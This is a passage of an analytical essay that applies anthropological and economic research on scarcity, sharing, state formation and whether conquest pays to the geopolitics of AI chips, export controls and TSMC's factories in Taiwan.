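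### Sharing under the same pressures

Townsend and colleagues describe several systems for coping with unpredictable loss. In one, Maasai herders in East Africa form partnerships called *osotua*, their word for umbilical cord. If one partner loses cattle to drought, disease or theft, the other gives animals without creating a debt. The gift keeps the partner alive, and that partner may be able to help the giver later.

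*The evolution of daily food sharing* (Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi, 2019) summarises a 2018 study by Ember, Skoggard, Ringen and Farrer, which found that customs of sharing beyond the household were ubiquitous in non-industrial societies. These customs were associated with occasional natural hazards that destroy food, much like those that predicted war in the 1992 study. Only about a third of societies shared food daily, and daily sharing had no connection with those hazards. Ringen and colleagues suspect that people share daily when their food supply varies daily, as a hunter's does. *Resource Stress Predicts Changes in Religious Belief and Increases in Sharing Behavior* (Skoggard, Ember and colleagues, 2020) again linked stress over resources to more sharing.

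Carol Ember worked on both the war studies and the sharing studies, and their findings are compatible. Hardship can lead a village both to feed its own unlucky households and to raid its neighbors. The sharing studies therefore refute the claim that hardship makes people generally selfish, but not the claim that it makes groups attack outsiders.

Buggle and Durante (2021) found that people in European regions where the climate varied more before industrialisation trust others more today. The effect came from variation during the growing season and was stronger in farming regions, as one would expect if crops were the reason. They argue that farmers at risk of a bad harvest traded more with other communities and were early to adopt political institutions that gave more people a say. Both the trade and the institutions would have rewarded trust.

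Hansson and Popov, in *Temperatures and Trust*, doubt that harsh climates build trust in this way. In a survey of 24,266 people in 298 regions of Europe and Central Asia, they found that people who experienced higher temperatures while growing up were more trusting than others in the same country. Both findings could be right, because Hansson and Popov studied temperatures during people's childhoods, while Buggle and Durante studied how much a region's climate varied over centuries. Neither study measured war, and Europeans fought one another constantly in the centuries when this trust was supposedly forming.

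The potato's arrival from the Americas allows a test of the opposite change, from less food to more. In *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) recorded battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa and treated the potato as a lasting increase in how much food some land could produce. They found that conflict fell considerably and stayed lower. In the 2017 version of the study, the decline lasted about two centuries and came from fewer civil conflicts.

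This counts against the idea that richer land attracts more war, but not against the idea that hardship causes violence. If more food brought peace, then too little food may have helped cause the earlier fighting. That fits poorly with the Embers' finding that chronic scarcity did not matter. The two findings may be compatible if the potato also reduced risk, because a farmer with two crops is less likely to lose everything in one bad year. The potato result mostly concerns fighting within states.

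### When people raid and when they share

Sharing helps neighbours much more when shocks hit them at different times. Take two villages that each lose their harvest in one year out of five. If the harvests fail independently, exactly one village loses its harvest in 32 years out of 100 on average (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32), and sharing can help in those years. Both lose their harvests in another 4. If the same weather always hits both, they fail together in 20 years out of 100, and sharing never helps because neither village has anything to spare.

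When villages' harvests vary independently, one may have food to spare while another is hungry. The hungry village could then seek help or raid its neighbor, so independent harvests alone don't determine whether villages cooperate or fight. A raid benefits the hungry village only if the food it seizes is worth more than the casualties it suffers and the help it loses in later bad years. Peace is therefore more likely when the villages expect to deal with each other for a long time and when the defenders can inflict heavy losses on raiders.

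Even old partnerships can fail when everyone suffers at once. Droughts and epidemics struck both the Maasai and their cattle in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a period the Maasai call *Emutai*, "the wiping out". Townsend and colleagues report that social relations broke down and war followed. When conditions improved, the Maasai revived their *osotua* partnerships.

Trade and storage give people ways other than sharing to insure themselves against shortages. Ringen and colleagues found that daily food sharing is less common in societies that keep livestock, store food or trade for it. A family with a full granary needs less help from its neighbours and has less reason to raid them. Townsend and colleagues add that Maasai households restock each other's herds less as they depend more on markets. A decline in sharing does not necessarily mean a rise in hostility, since people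 may have found other ways to insure themselves.

### Shortages of compute

Most countries are chronically short of compute. They have never had many AI chips and do not expect to get many soon. If the Embers are right, this kind of scarcity is the least likely to lead to war. However, evidence about farmers and hunters can only suggest how a modern government will behave.

Sudden shortages of AI chips, and the fear of them, come largely from political decisions. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including NATO allies such as Poland. It dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier controls, and in July it reversed that decision. These changes gave buyers good reason to fear the next decision, however many chips they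 already had.

Chinese developers responded partly by using fewer chips. DeepSeek had already shown how cheaply it could train a model, and in January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Alibaba and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, also released strong open-weight models that year. Open release helps a company that is short of chips, because much of the computing needed to serve users happens on other people's machines. It doesn't prove that a company is short of chips, though, since OpenAI had far more compute and also released open-weight models in August 2025.

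Chinese developers rent compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres in 2025, which American rules allowed at the time.

Smuggling is the most aggressive of the common responses. It breaks the exporting country's law, but smugglers pay for the chips, so it is closer to trade than to plunder.

States have also pooled resources. The European Union and its members jointly pay for supercomputers and divide the computing time among researchers and companies. By October 2025 they had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", centres that give start-ups access to such machines. The Indian government subsidises a common pool of chips that start-ups and universities can rent. These schemes help when users need the machines at different times, but they offer little protection if supply stops, because all the members buy from the same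 few companies.

The nearest thing to raiding has involved models rather than chips. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and so gain some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is correct, scarcity did encourage companies to take something without consent, though not by force.

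The argument that hardship leads to predation assumes that no cheaper remedy is available, and this is the premise that most clearly fails for compute. Training models more efficiently, renting compute and smuggling chips all cost far less than a war. These remedies work because an export ban on one country, like a local drought, leaves the neighbours supplied.

A long stoppage at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be more like the *Emutai*, because almost every buyer of advanced AI chips would lose new supplies at once. Renting or smuggling could only move existing chips around. The shock would be milder than a famine, because installed chips would keep working.

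The peaceful record so far is weak evidence about how countries would act in such a crisis. The United States began its broad controls on AI chips only in October 2022, wars between major powers are rare in any four-year period, and the countries under pressure still had other options. Not every response has been friendly either, since China restricted exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need, during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025.

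The cultural version of the argument applies even less to compute. Cao and colleagues describe habits that families passed on over many generations, in societies where losing the herd could ruin a household. No generation has yet grown up under a shortage of AI chips, and most citizens of a compute-poor country would not notice one. Developers and officials would, but they do not pass on a habit of fighting over chips to their children.

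Such habits can also fade when they stop being useful. In the Embers' data, societies that outsiders had pacified trained boys less for aggression than societies still at war. Societies pacified more than ten years before ethnographers first described them gave boys less of this training than those pacified later. These differences were barely statistically significant, but they suggest that parents respond to present dangers as well as inherited custom.

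A government can still decide quickly to attack because it fears a shortage, even if its people's character has not changed. Japan attacked the United States about four months after the oil embargo of 1941, far too soon for the loss of oil to have affected how Japanese parents raised their children.

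## Resources that can be defended, taxed or enclosed

The form of a resource can matter as much as its amount. Grain keeps for months in a store, where a tax collector can find it and carry it away, whereas cassava, a starchy root, rots soon after harvest. Anthropologists and economists have used such differences to explain why some societies defend territory, submit to conquerors or pay taxes, while others with just as much food do not.

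### When a resource is worth defending

In *Human Territoriality* (1978), the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith borrowed the rule of economic defendability from biologists who study birds. Under this rule, an animal defends a patch of ground only when the food it keeps for itself is worth more than the time, energy and risk of keeping others out.

Density matters because it shortens the boundary. A group that needs an amount of food F, from land that yields d per hectare, needs F/d hectares. If that land is a circle, the boundary is 2√(πF/d), so land with a quarter of the food has a boundary twice as long. Predictability matters because guards are wasted on ground that may turn out to be empty. Dyson-Hudson and Smith combined the two:

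| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense** | Groups defend territories | Groups move often and tell each other where the food is |
| **Sparse** | Groups keep to a home range but rarely defend it | Groups scatter and travel widely |

Their cases included two neighbouring peoples of the American West. The Paiute of Owens Valley had rich, fairly reliable wild plants, some of which they irrigated, and they defended territories. The Western Shoshone relied on pine nuts, which failed in different places each year, and did not defend territories.

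The rule has exceptions. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found that the most territorial lived where food was sparsest and most variable. She argued that they controlled who could join the group and made outsiders ask before using its land, which takes much less effort than patrolling a boundary in the desert. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) found more territorial ownership among foragers who lived more densely, fished more and fought more. Both the rule and a rival model predict these three results.

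Large AI data centres are dense and predictable, since billions of dollars' worth of chips fit behind one fence and stay there. The theory therefore predicts that owners will guard them and governments will claim an interest in them. Both happen, and in September 2024, for example, the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. This is weak evidence for the theory, since companies guard banks and warehouses too. Smuggling fits the theory more closely, because smugglers mostly get chips through resellers and shell companies before anyone installs them, when the chips are scattered and moving.

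Cashdan's version of the theory may describe compute better than the original. Customers can use a data centre from another continent, so guarding the building keeps out few of the people who want its output. Cloud companies check accounts and governments issue export licences, in effect deciding who may join the group. The theory also assumes that outsiders want to use the resource, but an enemy may want only to destroy it. Concentrating chips in one place makes them easier to protect from thieves but a better target for such an enemy.

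### Losers with nowhere to go

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro published the best-known theory of how enclosure produces states in *Science* in 1970. War is far more common than states, and it usually scatters people, so he looked for conditions in which it would unite them. His answer was circumscription, a situation in which the losers of a conflict have nowhere else to go and must submit. It works in steps:

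1. Farmers settle an area of good land that desert, mountains or sea enclose.
2. The population grows, and villages split until they have filled the good land.
3. Villages then fight each other for land.
4. The losers cannot move away, so they stay and pay tribute to the winners.
5. Winning villages become chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquer each other until one rules the area as a state.

Carneiro's example was the coast of Peru, where short rivers run from the Andes to the Pacific through desert. A defeated village in one of these valleys could not farm the desert or easily take land from crowded neighbours. In Amazonia, a defeated or overcrowded village could move into unoccupied forest, and no state formed. Montesquieu's explanation of despotism among the Tartars relied on the same mechanism. Carneiro also argued in the 1970 article that neighbouring peoples could enclose a group much as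 a desert does.

Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, argue that enclosure by neighbours was too common to explain why only a few groups formed states. Before modern times, they say, almost every group had neighbours on all the valuable land around it. Amazonia had empty forest when Carneiro worked there, partly because Old World diseases had killed so many of its people. In the New Guinea Highlands, dense farming populations were enclosed for five or six thousand years without forming a state.

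Zinkina and colleagues also used 166 societies to test whether villages fight to conquer each other. Only one of the 72 societies with no authority above the village fought to subjugate people or territory, while 42 fought for plunder. Nine of the 11 societies with four levels of authority above the village fought to subjugate. They conclude that conquest is more a result of states than a cause of them.

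That conclusion is too strong for the data. A village that conquers its neighbour gains a level of authority above the village and is no longer counted among the 72, so Carneiro would also expect few conquerors in that group. But he later changed his account of how chiefdoms begin. He proposed that villages ally for defence, and their war leaders gradually refuse to give up their powers when the fighting ends. Zinkina and colleagues point out that this could happen with or without circumscription. *Early State Formation* rejects the whole theory, partly because Carneiro's 1970 article placed Mexico's earliest state in the Valley of Mexico without naming a site or giving a reference.

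Better evidence comes from a place where the degree of enclosure changed. Mayoral and Olsson (2024), in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*, define circumscription as a ratio:

circumscription = productivity of the land the state controls / productivity of the land outside it

In ancient Egypt, the two parts of the ratio depended on rain from different sources. Summer rain in Ethiopia fed the Nile floods, while winter rain from the Mediterranean watered the land around the valley. Mayoral and Olsson reconstructed both from the chemistry of cave stalagmites and compared them with Egyptian political records from 2685 to 1140 BCE. When the surrounding land was wetter, the state grew weaker, as measured by the territory it held and the pyramids it built, and political instability followed after a delay. They argue that peasants who could live by herding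 outside the valley had less reason to put up with high taxes. This evidence concerns what keeps a state strong rather than how the first one formed, but it isolates the part of Carneiro's theory that matters most for compute, which is how good an alternative the losers have to submitting.

### Can the compute-poor go elsewhere?

A supplier's power over a customer depends on how much worse off the customer would be without that supplier. Suppose a company would gain 100 from renting American chips and 60 from its best alternative. The supplier can demand at most 40, in money or obedience. If the alternative improves to 90, the supplier can demand at most 10.

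Older chips are one alternative, at least for running finished models. Open-weight models are another, and their publishers cannot take them back once someone has downloaded them. But a country still needs chips to run them, and it cannot make a developer release the next version. A rival supplier can replace the American one entirely, but the country then depends on that supplier instead. Huawei also makes so few chips that it could supply only a handful of countries, not all those that might want to switch.

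How circumscribed a country is therefore depends on what it wants to do with AI. A health ministry that needs a model to summarise patient records has several alternatives, but a company that wants to train one of the world's best models has very few, because it needs huge numbers of recent chips.

The Emirati company G42 had that kind of ambition and gave way to American pressure. In 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American partners and chips, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This was a bargain, because G42 got something in return that a defeated Peruvian village was not offered by its conqueror, but G42 was the weaker side and its poor alternatives shaped the terms.

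### Crops that a tax collector can carry away

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) argues that the rise of the first states depended on appropriability, meaning how easily someone can take a resource and still use it. The usual account is instead that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus supported rulers, soldiers and officials. Cereals are easy to appropriate because they are compact and durable, and because they ripen together, so farmers must store them for the rest of the year. Many roots and tubers are harder to appropriate because they can stay in the ground until someone needs them, spoil soon after harvest, and are about 70 per cent water by weight.

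On this view, a tax can create the surplus that supports the tax collector. Suppose 100 farmers in a village grow just enough grain for 100 people, and a collector starts taking enough for 10. Some people starve or leave. The rest abandon the worst plots, so each farmer grows more on average. The village might settle at 85 farmers who grow enough for 95, and the collector can keep taking enough for 10 every year.

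Mayshar and colleagues also built a model in which farmers choose between cereals, which rulers can tax and bandits can steal, and tubers, which neither can take. If cereals yield 100 and tubers 80, farmers will grow cereals only as long as they lose less than a fifth of the crop. Farmers can therefore escape the state without moving, by growing tubers. A state can exist only where cereals yield so much more than tubers that the tax covers the cost of keeping bandits away. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls highly productive tubers "a curse of plenty", because they prevented states from forming.

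To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used an atlas of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. A simple comparison could mislead, since rulers might have made their subjects grow grain. The researchers therefore predicted each society's crop from how many more calories cereals could yield than tubers in the local climate, which rulers could not change. Growing cereals raised a society by a little more than one level, equivalent to moving from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Once they accounted for cereals, the productivity of the land made no difference.

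The exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492 provided a second test of the theory. Political hierarchy grew in regions where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over tubers, but not where they only made the land more productive. The theory may also help explain why fighting declined after the potato reached Europe, since soldiers can cart off stored grain but have to dig up potatoes.

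Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results from the atlas in a replication also called *The Origin of the State*, but found them fragile. When they included cereals and land productivity together, without accounting for differences between continents, the effect of cereals was no longer statistically significant; a result at least that strong would arise about one time in five if cereals had no effect. The effect also lost significance when they capped the most extreme 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage. In one version with controls for climate, land productivity predicted hierarchy but cereals did not. Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the evidence from the crop exchange or from archaeological sites.

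A different method gives the theory some support. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate which traits came first. Grain most likely came before states and predicted later taxation, while intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them. They warn that their model's assumptions limit what they can conclude about causes. Grain probably made taxation easier, but the evidence is too unsettled to rule out a role for productive land.

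### Who can tax compute

Like grain, chips are compact, durable and easy to count. An hour of computing is more like cassava, because nobody can store it and take it away later. A government that wants a share of compute will therefore find it easier to tax chips, electricity or customers' payments than computing time itself.

Chips are easiest to tax before they are dispersed among buyers. Most advanced chips come from a few factories and design companies, so a government with authority over either can take a share of each sale. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China.

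Host countries can tax property and electricity, both of which are hard to hide. But a developer can choose another site before it builds, and more than 30 American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax to attract developers. Once the building is full of chips, moving is expensive and the host can demand more. Unlike a farmer in the Nile valley, though, the owner can threaten to put its next generation of chips somewhere else if the host demands too much.

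Host countries can also ask for a share of the chips. A preliminary agreement reported in May 2025 would have let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

The owner has an advantage because it sets the price and collects the money. Its home government can tax the profits, while the host country may struggle to show how much of them came from machines on its territory. Appropriability therefore favours the companies that own chips and the countries that design and make them, and gives most hosts a smaller claim than the electricity used there might suggest.

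### States that people wanted

People may also have accepted early governments because they needed them. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) tests this against the idea that rulers formed states to extract wealth, using an episode around 2850 BCE when rivers in southern Iraq abruptly changed course. Farmers there depended on irrigation, so where a river moved away, they could grow nothing until several communities worked together to dig long canals. Governments would be more likely to form where there was still water if rulers were looking for something to tax, and where the water had gone if people needed help with canals.

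Allen and colleagues divided the region into 5-by-5-kilometre squares. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water did not change, before and after the river shifted. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, against an average of 6 per cent. The increase came from new states rather than the expansion of old ones. The chance that a square had a canal rose by 12 percentage points. The nearest city was also more likely to build a defensive wall, and the chance that its clay tablets recorded tribute doubled.

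The effect appeared only where many people already lived and the terrain made cooperation more rewarding. Elsewhere, people may have been better off leaving to live as nomads. The tablets suggest that the new governments mostly settled disputes and coordinated work, while the heads of extended families organised the labour. In *The origins of the state*, Benati and Guerriero (2020) also explain the first Mesopotamian states by cooperation. They argue that harsh conditions and new techniques led established groups to share political rights with people whose skills they needed.

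This is strong evidence against the view that extraction alone created the first states. It is weaker evidence against Mayshar and colleagues' argument, because farmers in southern Iraq grew cereals whether or not the river had moved, so the study could not compare cereals with tubers. The evidence also rests mainly on one river shift. Allen and colleagues accept that a government may start by coordinating canals and later use its power to extract.

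Enclosure seems to encourage both cooperation and war. David Schönholzer and Pieter François measured enclosure by comparing each area's farm productivity with that of the areas around it. *The Origins of States*, a blog post about their work, reports that 76 per cent of enclosed societies had public goods such as irrigation or food stores before they had a state, compared with 20 per cent of other societies. Organised warfare was also more common in enclosed societies. The post suggests that enclosure may explain the apparent effect of cereals, if enclosed societies were more likely to build stores.

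Losing a supply of chips that no single company can replace is the nearest equivalent of losing a river. The cooperative theory predicts that governments will then take on more of the work. China created a third state fund for its chip industry in May 2024, worth about $47 billion, after American export controls had cut its companies off from the best chips and some of the machines for making them. This fits the prediction only loosely, because China had already set up funds in 2014 and 2019. The European Union also started its joint supercomputer programme in 2018, before the controls. In both cases existing governments expanded their role, whereas in Iraq people who had lived without a state formed one.

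### People tied to land

All of these theories concern people who had to live near their food. A ruler who conquered a valley gained farmers who would keep growing grain because they would otherwise go hungry. A large data centre employs relatively few people and, like a chip factory, might not keep running for whoever seized it. Its customers may be in other countries. Losing access might cost them money or put them behind their competitors, but most could survive without accepting a new ruler. The threat that taxpayers will leave also restrains a ruler less if AI supplies most of the government's income.

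The theories are therefore more useful for explaining how a supplier imposes terms on a dependent customer than for predicting war between great powers. The United States can attach conditions to the chips it offers the Emirates, much as an Egyptian ruler could tax farmers who had nowhere better to go. China, however, has its own territory, tax base and electricity, and cutting off its chip supply does not put its people under American rule.

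The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn suggested in 1990 that circumscription might apply to the whole world, because no state can leave it, and that this would push states towards political unification. The New Guinea Highlands are a reason to doubt this, because people there were enclosed and fought often for thousands of years, but no group ever ruled the rest.

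## Whether conquest pays, and the case of Taiwan's chip factories

No country has gone to war to take a chip factory, so the evidence on whether it would pay comes from older conquests of oil fields and industrial cities. Capture is profitable only if

value × share that survives × share the attacker can use > cost of war and occupation + losses that others impose

Value here means what the resource would be worth to the attacker if it were undamaged and working normally. Suppose this value is 100, half the resource survives the fighting, and the attacker gets 40 per cent of normal output from what remains. The gain is 20, so the attack is profitable only if the war, occupation and any retaliation together cost less than 20.

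Germany and Japan both tried to gain oil by conquest in the Second World War. German troops reached the Soviet oil town of Maikop in August 1942, but Soviet engineers had wrecked the wells, and Germany got almost no oil before it lost the town the following January. Japan had more success in the Dutch East Indies, where its engineers repaired much of the damage to the oil fields. But American submarines sank so many tankers that hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan by 1945.

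### What Germany took from occupied Europe

The political scientist Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that conquering an industrial country can still pay. Many scholars had believed it no longer could, because factories need workers, and workers can strike, sabotage machines or rebel. The book examines five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the German Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied western Europe, and Soviet-dominated eastern Europe.

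Liberman concluded that a conqueror ruthless enough to suppress resistance could take a great deal. He argued that industrialisation even helps the conqueror, because a rich country has more to take, modern technology makes it easier to watch people, and townspeople who own no land must work or starve. By his conservative estimate, a conquered industrial country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

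France is the clearest example. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports that French payments to Germany rose from 19.5 per cent of GDP in 1940, when the occupation lasted only half the year, to 55.5 per cent in 1943. The true shares were somewhat lower, because GDP figures miss the black market, but the payments also leave out goods that the Germans seized. Over the whole occupation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. By comparison, the indemnity France paid after losing to Prussia in 1871 was 25 per cent of one year's GDP.

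Most of this took little force. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, far more than it cost. It also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the Reichsmark by about half, which made French goods cheap for German buyers. The Banque de France created francs and credited them to an account that the Germans used to buy what they wanted.

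Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. They attribute the difference to politics. Money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. Germany never had complete control, and Dutch farmers hid perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of their production, but this did not greatly hinder the occupiers.

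These figures show what Germany gained after conquest. It extracted wealth from France for four years, then lost the war and everything it had conquered. Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the fighting, sanctions and the response of other states, and he accepted that conquest usually does not pay when they are included. His evidence therefore supports the left side of the inequality but does not address most of the right side.

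Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, adds that Liberman's cases may be unusually favourable to the conqueror. They include only countries that lost and then submitted enough for the victor to start extracting wealth. The weak resistance that made France easy to defeat probably also made it easy to exploit, and Britain might have been much less profitable to occupy.

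Brooks also doubts that conquest paid in the only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire in eastern Europe. One estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that the Soviet Union was subsidising its allies there by $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

### Production that crosses borders

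Brooks mainly argues that the economies of rich countries have changed since 1945 in ways that reduce what a conqueror can get from them, even if nobody resists.

Companies now spread production over several countries. An invader could once take a whole car industry by taking the country that had it, but today might get a factory that makes only transmissions, and would have to build the missing plants, convert existing ones or buy the other parts abroad. Foreign companies would also look for another supplier, since sanctions or bombing could stop the captured factory at any time. Technology is also dispersed. IBM, Siemens and Toshiba formed an alliance in 1992 to share the cost of developing a new chip, so an invader who conquered one partner's country would have gained only part of the design.

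Advanced economies also depend more on skilled people, who can flee and leave behind machines that may be of little use without them. Investors are reluctant to fund risky new products when a conqueror could confiscate the profits. Skilled work is also harder to supervise, because an overseer can count the coal a miner digs but cannot easily tell whether an engineer at a screen is solving a problem or shirking.

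These are deductions, untested because no highly advanced economy has been conquered recently, and Brooks says none of them is decisive alone. He also allows for an exception that matters for chips. If the captured stage of production is very important and buyers have few alternatives, the conqueror may be able to charge high prices, at least until buyers find another supplier.

### Wars for oil

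Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, finds that countries have almost never started a war to get oil, even though oil should be easier to profit from than an advanced factory. Oil has buyers everywhere and does not depend on the loyalty of engineers.

Meierding examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas, or that people thought did. They ranged from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars. She looked at why each began, and sorted those in which oil was a motive into three groups:

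- **Oil spats.** About 20 were minor clashes to obtain oil, mostly without deaths and generally between countries that were already hostile. None grew into a larger conflict.
- **Oil campaigns.** Some governments attacked oil regions during wars that they had started for other reasons, as Germany did in the Caucasus and Japan in the Dutch East Indies.
- **Oil gambits.** The only one was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

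She attributes the rarity of oil wars to four obstacles. An invasion is expensive and can damage the wells. Occupation is difficult even for the strongest countries. Other states may respond with sanctions or force. The foreign companies that many countries rely on to finance and run oil production may refuse to invest in conquered territory. *Good Authority* traces the belief in oil wars to the mistaken assumption that foreign oil is worth as much to a country as its own.

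The price of oil seems to make little difference to whether countries fight over it. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion to her book, Meierding notes that countries avoided oil wars when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. Importers could usually buy what they needed. She also suggests that timing mattered. Empires fought for gold, spices and salt in earlier centuries, but by the time oil became valuable enough to fight over, conquered peoples were more likely to resist foreign rule and other states more likely to punish plunder.

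Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the hardest case for this account. Iraq was in debt after its war with Iran, and Kuwait was producing more oil than it had agreed to, which pushed down the price. Meierding accepts that Saddam Hussein wanted to stop this, but argues from captured Iraqi records that he invaded mainly out of fear. Saddam believed the United States was engineering Iraq's economic crisis to remove him, and that conquering Kuwait was his only remaining way to survive.

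This explains why Saddam felt desperate, but oil is still part of why he invaded. A ruler who invades an oil producer because he needs control of its oil to survive is fighting for oil. The same is true of Japan in 1941, whatever had started its war in China. Meierding's evidence is strong against the idea that valuable oil is enough to cause a war, but weaker against the idea that a government will seize a resource once it believes that its survival depends on it and that it has run out of other ways to get it. Her own conditions for an oil gambit are almost exactly these.

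Others argue that oil does attract attacks. A statistical study summarised by PoliSciData found that countries with large oil reserves are more often the targets of military action, and that large deposits go with more intense disputes. Disputes are also more common when oil lies close to a border. Oil wealth per person made no difference. According to the study, this is evidence that the effect does not come mainly from how oil income changes a country's domestic politics, and wars over resources are among the likely explanations.

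Meierding looked only at territory with oil, so her 180 cases cannot show whether oil makes fighting more likely. The statistical study can, but it cannot show whether the attackers wanted the oil. They may have wanted a coastline or a pipeline route, or to stop a neighbour from buying weapons with its oil income. So oil may make disputes more common even if it is very rarely worth a war.

### Could an invader run TSMC's factories?

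TSMC's factories in Taiwan would tempt an attacker more than almost any other industrial site if value were all that mattered, but the other terms in the inequality are much less favourable to an attack.

The buildings might survive an invasion. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment working again within ten hours. But it still had its engineers, spare parts, electricity and suppliers, and many of these would be missing after an invasion.

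ASML's lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts from abroad. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for the most advanced processes, and American companies dominate chip-design software. The chip designs come largely from American customers such as Nvidia. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories could not operate without constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

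Staff could also easily disable a factory on purpose by damaging machines, wiping the settings for each production step or leaving. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely if China invaded.

Occupied France shows that such obstacles can sometimes be overcome. The Germans got most of what they wanted because French managers and officials kept the factories running. Taiwanese engineers who could not escape might do the same. China also has its own experienced chipmakers, and its largest foundry, SMIC, has made fairly advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. Chinese engineers could probably keep some of TSMC's older production lines going and learn from the newer ones.

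China might even persuade foreign suppliers to help. Brooks's exception applies strongly here because customers could not replace TSMC for years. Beijing could offer to keep selling chips to the world if ASML and others kept the factories supplied, and governments facing a severe shortage might accept. European countries kept buying Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because they had no quick substitute.

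Even so, capture looks like a poor investment. French factories in 1940 mostly needed coal, metal and labour, and their output still fell during the occupation, which Liberman blames on shortages of raw materials. A leading chip factory needs far more supplies from countries that would probably be hostile to China. A war over Taiwan would also cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, according to a 2024 estimate by Bloomberg Economics, and China would bear a large part of that.

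### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that the chip industry protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison popularised this idea in a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield*. It combines two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true: that China will not attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

China's need for TSMC's chips has become a weaker restraint on attacking Taiwan. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cites a report that only 6 per cent of the chips China used in 2020 came from its own factories, and calls TSMC China's most important supplier. Since then, American rules have stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for most Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) reports that Chinese regulators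 were also considering a proposal to bar firms such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC.

American dependence on Taiwan's chip industry has grown. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first custom chip. This gives the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A government might also decide that a war would destroy the chips it was trying to protect.

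TSMC is gradually moving some production abroad. Its first factory in Arizona began large-scale production in late 2024, using a process a generation behind its best. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, and it later said that about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity would eventually be in Arizona. It has also opened a factory in Japan and is building one in Germany, both for less advanced chips.

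President Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before competition over AI reaches a decisive stage, because the factories face shortages of labour and water while AI models advance quickly. Ending the dependence on Taiwan would also require packaging the chips in Arizona. Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made there in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

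Making more chips in Arizona would make Taiwan less valuable to conquer, but it would also mean the United States would lose less by abandoning Taiwan. Which effect matters more depends on what is deterring China. If China is deterred by the prospect of fighting the United States, moving the factories could make an attack more likely.

### The broken nest

McKinney and Harris propose using the industry as a threat. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore want to deter an attack by making victory too expensive, rather than by threatening a war between great powers.

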